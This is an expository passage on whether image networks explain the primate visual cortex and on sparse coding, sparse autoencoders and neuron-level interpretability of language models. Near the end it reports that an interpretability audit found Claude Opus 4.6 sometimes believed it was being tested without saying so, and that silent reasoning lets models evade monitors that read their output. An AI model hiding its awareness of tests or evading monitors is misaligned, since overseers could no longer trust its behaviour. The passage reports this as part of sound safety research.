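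Brain-Score, a public leaderboard launched in 2018, combines many such tests. Its tests for V4 and IT use 2,560 pictures and recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*). Each of these tests fits the weights on 90% of the pictures, evaluates them on the other 10%, and repeats this ten times. A separate behavioural test checks whether networks and primates confuse the same objects.

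The method dates from 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to categorise objects could predict about half of the variation in the responses of IT neurons, much more than earlier models could. Its last layers predicted IT best and its middle layers predicted V4 best, although nobody had trained the network on brain recordings. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the network even outperformed one trained directly to predict the neurons' responses. These results suggested an optimisation explanation, that IT neurons respond as they do because such responses are a good way to recognise objects.

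### Better recognition stopped bringing better predictions

If that explanation were complete, networks that recognise objects better should also predict IT better. For several years they did. Linsley and colleagues found that, in Brain-Score's results, predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then worsened as accuracy rose further. A second set of recordings showed the same reversal. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicted IT only as well as a small network from 2019.

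Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying their size and the number of training pictures, and found a plateau instead of a decline. If $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations, their fitted curves are

$$\text{neural score} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad \text{behavioural score} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

On these curves, the neural score never exceeds 0.48, however much the network is trained. The behavioural score approaches 1, but each halving of the remaining gap requires $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, times as much computation.

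Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found a plateau in all eight datasets they examined in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. The datasets included recordings from fMRI, which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, and MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The table gives their scores for six of the datasets when the map from network to brain is fitted to all the available recordings.

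| Recordings | Pictures | Score with a separate linear map for each subject | Score with a map partly shared between subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey electrodes | 22,248 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Human fMRI, first dataset | 70,000 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Human fMRI, second dataset | 8,640 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Human MEG | 22,248 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Human EEG, first dataset | 16,740 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Human EEG, second dataset | 22,248 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

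Fitting the map to more recordings raised scores more than enlarging the networks or training them for longer. A score can therefore rise without any change in the network, and scores from different datasets are not comparable.

Networks of different designs also reached similar scores once they had enough training. After little training, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual system did well, while vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, did poorly. Networks that learned without labels, or by matching pictures to captions, reached similar scores too, which weakens the claim that categorising objects is the task that shaped IT. Gokce and Schrimpf found that certain convolutional networks matched the neurons fairly well before any training, so some of the score does not depend on learning.

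It is unclear why one group found a decline and the other a plateau. Linsley and colleagues compared existing networks that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf controlled the training. But the existing networks that Gokce and Schrimpf added as a check also followed the plateau. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) supports the decline. It compared, picture by picture, how strongly network and monkey activity favoured one category over another. Across 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to monkey V4 and IT (correlation −0.70).

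Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate networks have learned to use features that primates do not. In an online game, they had people mark the parts of a picture most useful for recognising the object. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, sometimes including the background or a watermark. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks predicted neural activity in IT better.

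### The case that these networks are mechanisms

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins argue that image networks can be mechanistic explanations despite having no spikes or ion channels. They add two conditions to Kaplan's 3M requirement and call the result 3M++.

The first condition is that the model must run, meaning that it performs the task on new examples of the input the brain receives and predicts how the brain responds to them. A diagram with a box labelled "object recognition" fails because it cannot take a photograph as input. The condition also limits what a modeller can leave out. A model may omit ion channels if it can recognise objects and predict firing rates without them, but one that reduced each brain area to a single number would probably fail.

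The second condition concerns the mapping between model and brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers can study "monkey IT" in general only by matching one monkey's IT to another's. Cao and Yamins propose matching models to brains in the same way. For V4 and IT, they provisionally choose the weighted sum in the equation above, with another monkey's neurons in place of the network's units. By this measure, V4 in one monkey is more similar to V4 in another monkey than to IT in the same animal. A network that fully met this condition would predict a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do. Cao and Yamins cite an unpublished estimate that one monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of about 0.8, compared with about 0.7 for the 2014 network.

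These conditions rule out some models that predict well. The seven-layer network that imitates a single cortical neuron does not meet them, because its layers do not correspond to parts of the cell. A huge network with only one layer might recognise objects, but it would not meet them either, because the ventral stream has several areas in sequence.

Cao and Yamins map artificial units only to firing rates, which is a good answer to critics who object that the units lack biological detail. But Cao and Yamins accept that a complete mechanistic model would have to predict everything predictable about the neurons' responses. Larger networks and more training no longer bring the predictions much closer to that standard.

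### Why different networks can score alike

A weighted sum can hide large differences between networks. Suppose a neuron's response equals $x$, the amount of curvature in a picture, and let $y$ be the amount of red. Network A has one unit for $x$ and one for $y$, while network B has a unit for $x + y$ and another for $x - y$. Both predict the neuron perfectly, A with weights of 1 and 0 and B with weights of one half, because

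$$\tfrac12(x + y) + \tfrac12(x - y) = x$$

Yet network B has no unit for curvature. A third network could have A's two units and a thousand others that compute things no brain computes, and it would get the same perfect score because the map can give the extra units a weight of zero.

Cao and Yamins recognise that weighted sums are probably too permissive. For example, IT has many neurons that respond specifically to faces, and a weighted sum need not preserve their number. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore looks for the strictest kind of map that still works between animals, and applies it between network and brain in both directions, so that the brain must also predict the network. The network with a thousand extra units would fail this test. The study found that strict maps could still predict neurons well and favoured networks whose units have positions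 on a sheet, as neurons in the cortex do.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether scoring would identify the right model if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain recordings with activity from artificial networks whose design they knew. The usual scores did not reliably identify the correct design, and the result depended partly on the choice of pictures.

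*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated zebrafish. A search guided by a language model found models that predicted the fish's neural activity with top accuracy on ordinary test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli. When the search was given information about the fish's circuit structure, it recovered the mechanism.

The same problem has appeared in studies of hearing. Mariya Toneva's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) describes how language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. Longer written words usually have more sounds, so a model that represents word length can predict a brain area that responds to sounds. When Toneva's group removed information about word length from a model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory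 cortex. They thought to check this because researchers already understand that area fairly well. In a less familiar area, they might have taken the good prediction as a sign of shared processing.

### Psychological tests and the five guidelines

In 2022 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychological research on vision. They also objected to testing models on collections of photographs, where many features occur together, so a good prediction does not show which feature produced it. In ordinary photographs, a network that relies on texture can give the same answers as a person who relies on shape. One experiment separated the two by filling the outline of a cat with elephant skin. People saw a cat, but standard networks of the time usually labelled it an elephant.

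Later networks trained on much more data rely more on shape, so this failure may not last. The objection to ordinary photographs is harder to answer, and some researchers now design images that avoid it. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes images built to make models disagree, such as an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. People's answers to such images can match one model better than the other, even if both models are nearly perfect on normal digits.

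Some of the dispute between Bowers and the defenders of networks is about words. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, offer five guidelines for sorting it out. Carl Craver, who helped to develop the original 3M requirement, is one of the nine authors. They ask researchers to

1. define "explanation";
2. specify what about the visual system they want to explain;
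3. specify which features of the model are supposed to match the brain;
4. consider how much of an explanation the model provides, since no model provides all of it;
5. clarify how much of the model, or of its mapping to the brain, must be intelligible, and to whom.

Someone who requires an accurate account of the visual system's causal structure will take the mismatches that Bowers and colleagues report as decisive. Cao and Yamins require a model to capture only the features that matter for a chosen task. The two sides also want to explain different things. Cao and Yamins focus on quick object recognition and the firing rates involved, while Bowers and colleagues want a model of human vision that explains the results of controlled experiments. A network could account for quick recognition and its firing rates without explaining those results.

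The fourth guideline answers the complaint that networks are incomplete, which their defenders admit they are. The fifth reveals a deeper disagreement. Cao and Yamins doubt that the visual system has a concise algorithm of the kind Marr described at his middle level. Anyone who thinks an explanation needs such an algorithm will not be satisfied by a network, however well it scores.

The third guideline leaves open whether a network's successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but experiments can answer this. In 2022 Sexton and Love fed recorded brain activity into layers of a network and checked whether the network could still categorise pictures. Colaço and colleagues report that even activity from early visual areas let the network do so only when fed into a late layer. This is evidence against a simple match between layers and areas, and prediction scores alone would not have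 revealed it.

### Controlling neurons and copying V1

Researchers can go beyond correlation by using a network to control neurons. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images meant to make chosen sites in monkey V4 fire more than they did for any natural image tested. Other images were meant to activate one site while keeping others quiet. The method often worked, though imperfectly. Because these images look very different from photographs, the network's predictions could depend less on features that merely occur together in ordinary scenes.

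This is stronger evidence than a good score on photographs. It shows that the network captures much of what V4 responds to, but not that the steps leading to V4 are the same. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) extends the approach by using a model to guide electrical stimulation that changes how monkeys respond in visual tasks.

Researchers have also built a model of part of the visual cortex into a network. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues found that networks whose activity better matched V1 were harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. They then built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first stage of an ordinary image network. The V1 model contains filters for edges of various sizes and angles, based on measurements from monkeys, and adds random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. On a combined test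 of adversarial perturbations and common corruptions such as blur, VOneNets outperformed the original networks by 18% while remaining accurate on clean pictures.

This experiment changed the network and measured the effect, so it supports a causal claim about the front end. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from resembling V1, because engineers also use random noise alone as a defence against adversarial perturbations. In a 2021 follow-up, members of the same team called the improvement on common corruptions small and found that different versions of the front end helped with different corruptions.

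Hand-designed models can still match V1 better than deep networks do. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* compared several kinds of model with fMRI responses from eight people to 515 photographs. The models included accurate image networks, models built to imitate V1, and older hand-designed models such as HMAX from 1999.

Whether training a network to resist adversarial perturbations makes it more brain-like depends on the measure. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, networks trained this way were less similar to monkey V4 and IT than typical networks were. But in the online game run by Linsley and colleagues, a network trained this way came closest to relying on the same parts of a picture as people did.

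### Models trained on brain recordings

Newer models learn directly from brain recordings. Many are foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. In 2025 Andreas Tolias and colleagues released one for the mouse visual cortex. Weiler reports in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that they trained it on neural activity recorded while mice watched action films.

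Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, report that this model accurately predicts responses to new kinds of stimuli and in new animals. It also captures information about the neurons' types, dendrite shapes and connections, which prediction alone would not require. Serre and Pavlick point out that the model still does not explain how the circuits compute.

Meta's TRIBE v2, announced in March 2026, predicts human fMRI responses to pictures, sounds and language. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) says the company used data from more than 700 volunteers, and that the model can make predictions for people, languages and tasks it was not trained on. On the cleanest recordings, its predictions correlated at about 0.4 with the group's responses, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. The model predicted the average response of a new group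 better than most individual members' scans did. Noise in each person's scan, which averaging removes, helps explain this result. In simulation, TRIBE v2 also reproduced classic experiments that locate brain regions specialised for faces, places and written words.

Some researchers hope to use such models for experiments that would be impractical in people. The Noema model (Adeli, 2026) lets a researcher change the predicted activity of one visual region and see how the predictions for other regions change. Its results match the correlations between regions in real scans better than a simpler model's do.

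However, activity in two regions can be correlated because a third drives both. A model that has learned this correlation might predict that stimulating one region changes the other, even if the stimulation would have no such effect in a real brain. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses, which seems reasonable as long as experiments then test the ones that pass.

### Prediction, understanding and the body

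In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this approach in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. The question also matters for funding, because several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such models.

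The best argument for optimism is that a model trained on some animals can often predict activity in others, which suggests that brains share patterns of activity that a model can learn. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that such a model can also help identify which visual area a mouse neuron comes from, and distinguish 11 types of excitatory cell, from activity alone. It notes that doctors might one day use the predictions to choose which neurons to stimulate, even if nobody understands the model. But a model with a huge number of parameters may never yield laws as simple as Newton's.

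Serre and Pavlick compare the risk to Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles upon circles to predict the planets' motions accurately but was wrong about how they move. They also cite researchers who trained foundation models on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits well but failed on related physics problems, so they had apparently not learned the laws.

Serre and Pavlick propose supplementing prediction with mechanistic interpretability to find out how a model makes its predictions, then testing whether the brain uses the same mechanism. Toneva's experiment on word length shows why this is worthwhile. Examining the model's internals revealed that a good prediction had an uninteresting cause, which a better score could not have shown.

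One argument for modelling the body is that a brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles and other parts of the body. Another is that the body's mechanics help produce behaviour. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes a video of a recently dead trout whose body undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Someone who trained a network to reproduce a trout's swimming might conclude that the brain computes every movement, when the water and the shape of the fish produce some of them.

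The essay also criticises models in which signals travel only from the eye towards the cortex. Most of the input to the relay between the retina and V1 comes from sources other than the retina, including V1 itself. The essay recommends connecting models of the fly's wiring to a simulated body moving in a simulated world. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* likewise calls for models in which the brain, body and environment affect one another.

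How much the body matters depends on the task being modelled. It is essential for walking, where each step changes what the animal senses next. It matters less for recognising a picture that appears briefly while a monkey keeps its eyes still, and most studies that score networks against the ventral stream use still pictures. A model of recognition without a body may therefore be adequate for that task but not for natural vision, in which animals move their eyes and heads to see better.

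In principle, a network could learn the body's effects from enough recordings. *Why neural foundation models work* argues that this is probably impractical because those effects also depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole history.

### Inferring an algorithm from similar responses

Even if neuroscientists worked out the steps by which IT recognises a face, an artificial network that predicted IT's responses very well might take different steps. Accurate prediction shows only that a weighted sum of the network's activity contains much of the information in the neurons' responses. As with any algorithmic explanation, researchers would have to look inside the network to check whether it takes the same steps. Proposals to make AI safer by building in models of human senses need the same check, because a model that matches people on ordinary input may not match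 them on unusual input.

Inferences from networks to brains have the same weakness. For example, adding a particular pattern to a language model's internal activity can make it produce a word's opposite, such as "bad" for "good". Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for a similar arrangement of concepts in human brain activity. The hypothesis comes from language models, but testing it in humans requires recordings from people.

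A low score is equally hard to interpret. The EEG and MEG scores in the table are much lower than those from monkey electrodes, but Gokce and colleagues estimate that they would keep rising if more recordings were used to fit the map. A network could share an algorithm with the brain and still score poorly. Better evidence would come from disrupting the same proposed step in both systems and checking whether they then make the same mistakes.

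## Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to language models

The image networks in the previous section learned to recognise objects. An older model of the primary visual cortex (V1) learned only to represent photographs with few units active at a time, an approach called sparse coding. It developed filters much like those of V1 cells. AI researchers now use nearly the same mathematics to look for features inside language models.

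### Describing a photograph with few patterns

Simple cells are V1 neurons that respond to an edge or stripe at one place, at one angle and of roughly one width. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether an efficient code for natural images would have filters with these three properties. They treated each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns:

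$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at a point, $\phi_i$ is a pattern, and $a_i$ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The patterns stay the same for every patch and the amounts change. Training looks for patterns and amounts that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\Big(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of $S$, including $|x|$ and $\log(1+x^2)$, with similar results. All three favour codes in which most amounts are near zero. For example, the amounts (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same sum of squares, but with $\log(1+x^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$ the penalty is 1.39 for the first pair and 1.10 for the second.

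For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and found the amounts of each that minimized the error plus the penalty. After every 100 patches, it changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It also controlled the strength of the patterns, because otherwise it could have reduced the penalty by making the patterns stronger and the amounts smaller.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were short edges or stripes, at many positions, angles and sizes. On average, the patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the filters of real simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide.

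Principal components analysis, a standard method that only makes the amounts uncorrelated, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of which did not resemble what any known cell responds to. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relationship among many pixels. Olshausen and Field also tested their program on artificial images made from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts.

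### What the model explained about V1

This is an optimisation explanation, in which edge-like filters are a good solution for a system that has to preserve the information in natural images while keeping few units active. Olshausen and Field wanted sparseness because it makes the units more statistically independent, which helps later stages of vision extract the structure of a scene. They did not mention energy, and their penalty differs from the energy penalty in the earlier two-neuron example. That penalty was mean squared activity, which is equal for (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) after rounding. A penalty on $|x|$ is closer to a fixed penalty for each spike.

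The filters are only weak evidence that V1 minimises this objective function. Olshausen and Field noted that several other learning methods based on similar principles might produce similar results. Networks trained to label photographs also usually develop edge-like filters in their first layer, without any penalty on activity.

The model also doesn't explain how cells compute the code. Olshausen and Field pointed out that a network with local connections could carry out their equations, with units inhibiting each other when their patterns overlap, but they did not compare this network with the wiring of V1. The amounts in their model can be negative, unlike firing rates. Modellers have since obtained similar filters from simulated spiking neurons that learn only from information available at each synapse. Neurons could therefore learn such a code, though this doesn't establish that V1 learns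 it that way. The 1996 model also left out how some simple cells detect the direction of movement and how neurons at later stages respond.

### More features than units

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Interpretability researchers hoped that each number would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous example, a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

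The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87) \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When several features are active, their directions add together. We read a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, adding the results, and setting a negative total to zero.

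| Active features | Activation of the two units | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active, too low when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Neither unit represents a single feature, and someone who studied only the left-hand unit would find that all three features affect it.

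### The sparse autoencoder

In the example we know the directions. In a real model, researchers have only the activations and must find the directions, much as Olshausen and Field had only the image patches. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations $x$ of a larger one:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

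The encoder, with weights $W_e$ and biases $b_e$, turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero. The decoder, with weights $W_d$ and biases $b_d$, rebuilds the activation from them. The loss $L$ again combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction that corresponds to a pattern $\phi_i$, and $f_i$ corresponds to the amount $a_i$. Training usually fixes the length of each column at 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using longer columns and smaller strengths.

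In the three-feature example, the columns of $W_d$ would be the three directions. They add up to zero, so the strengths (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) rebuild the activation (1, 0) just as well as the strengths (1, 0, 0). But their penalty is 2.5 times as large, so training favours the answer with one active feature.

An SAE differs from the 1996 model in two main ways. It usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, whereas the 1996 model had 192 patterns for 256 pixels. Olshausen and Field examined codes with more features than inputs, called "overcomplete", in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). An SAE also computes the strengths in one pass instead of searching for the best ones. If features 1 and 2 are both active, a search for the exact answer with the lowest sparsity penalty finds (1, 1, 0), but an encoder with the three directions as its weights gives (0.5,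 0.5, 0). No choice of weights and biases would let this encoder get the strengths right for every feature alone and for every pair.

The penalty makes all the strengths slightly too small, so many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop it and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

### What the features have shown

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers raised the feature's strength, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The features are often easy to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found one for percent signs and another for adverbs such as "often" in Pythia 160M, a small language model.

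SAEs remain in use. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version for activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. The May 2026 issue reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. A feature can therefore be easy to describe but have little influence on what the model does.

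Some researchers hoped that a complete list of a model's features might let them verify a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. This assumes that the model has one correct list and that an SAE can find it.

### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested this assumption by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions matched closely and their decoder directions did too. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

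A single run misses some features that make sense to people. One of the unmatched features, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active.

Earlier studies had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of random seed, and previous work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier SAEs were smaller and used an activity penalty instead of TopK. In their own tests, both smaller SAEs and SAEs with a penalty agreed more often. The effect of size suggests that bigger SAEs may not converge on the true list of features.

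The features an SAE learns also depend on its size. A larger SAE may split one feature into several more specific ones. If it has both a feature for words starting with "L" and one for the word "lion", the general feature can fail to activate on "lion", even though the word starts with "L".

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful account of the disagreement between runs. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or form, but together they often span the same small region of activation space in every run. For example, if activations spread evenly in all directions across a plane, three directions 120 degrees apart describe them equally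 well however we rotate the set. Two runs will therefore probably find different directions but the same plane.

This makes SAEs more trustworthy for finding a model's most influential features. It doesn't help much with proving that a model lacks some feature, because a given run could miss a rare but dangerous one. The many feature lists are alternative descriptions of the same weights, like the many circuits that can account for one behaviour.

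### Decomposing the weights instead

A faithful description of a model's activations may still not describe how the model computes them. An SAE or a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input) is a new network with its own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the new network's features are therefore hard to relate to the original model's weights, which makes it hard to edit the model precisely or predict its behavior on unfamiliar text.

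Their alternative is to divide up the weights. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Piece $c$ measures how far the incoming activation extends along $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. An extra network estimates how much the model needs each piece for each token. Training tries to keep the number of needed pieces small, while requiring that the output barely change when the others are weakened or removed in any combination.

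"Any combination" matters because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, and someone who only tested removing both would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They got about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 for a typical token. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) and the share of its training the original model had completed when it performed equally well.

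| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces weakened at random, as far as their estimated importance allows | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero kept | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the ones the method marks as needed leave out a good deal. SAEs have the same problem. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features gave a model that performed like one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The decomposition covered a whole model rather than one layer, but that model was tiny compared with GPT-4. The decomposition also failed badly when the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20.

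The decomposition balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders did when each method used its usual training goal, but not consistently when the goals matched. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which is direct evidence that at least some of the pieces take part in the computation.

### The return to neurons

Other researchers now question whether models need decomposing at all. Cammarata, who helped to find the original evidence for superposition in image networks, argues that it was misread. In the old network InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them did. Cammarata attributes most remaining oddities to neurons that pick up new patterns by association. For instance, one neuron in a language model first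 detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative sides are counted separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to ignore.

Studies of what neurons do to a model's output are more informative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token in the specialised blocks ("experts") of a Qwen model, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron may still contribute different concepts at different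 moments. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

A reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) extended the silencing test to 23 open models. For the same 2.9% rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%. Because the largest model has far more neurons in total, its smaller share still amounted to about 20 times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a complete explanation of one prediction would have to cover a very large number of them.

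These results weaken the claim that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but they don't rule out superposition. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, each of the four layers has 3,072 neurons, and all 12,288 write to a shared list of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so some of the neurons' outputs must overlap. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

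In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models with selected neurons about as well as with trained methods. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on what models are thinking at other levels of description. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading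 what they write may catch less misbehaviour. Anthropic also has to investigate actual incidents, which often requires working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar move. It published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, and later announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems.

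One tool that has gained ground at Anthropic keeps the autoencoder but replaces the sparse code with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers can read the descriptions directly, whereas the output of SAEs and similar tools has to be interpreted (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). However, training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true, so the team checked its findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now support monitors in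 everyday use but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Whether language models are sparse for the brain's reason

The mathematics of sparse coding carried over from V1 to language models because it requires only that a few patterns can describe each data point. The data can be pixels or activations, and no term in the equations represents a neuron.

An SAE can't show whether or why language models are themselves sparse, because its training forces its features to be sparse whatever the data. The silencing experiments are better evidence because they act on the model's own neurons. They suggest that a minority of these neurons account for most of the model's computation on each token.

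Spikes use energy, which may help to explain why activity in the brain is sparse. Developers usually train language models without penalizing activity, and sparse activity doesn't normally save computing time, because chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. The energy explanation therefore fails for these models, even if their activity is sparse.

Olshausen and Field's own reasoning is more likely to apply to language models. They conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few items from a large set can describe any one image. Text may well be similar, since a sentence about a bridge is rarely also about tax law. Superposition would be another reason for sparsity. In the three-feature example, the readings become inaccurate when several features are active together, so a model that has to fit many features into few dimensions would predict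 better if it kept most of them inactive at any one time.

Cammarata's explanation doesn't depend on crowding. A small image network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A network with 50 specialised car neurons would use only a few of them for any one picture. If neurons in language models also become more specialised as the models get larger, that could explain why larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token.

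## Lesion experiments in brains, a microprocessor and language models

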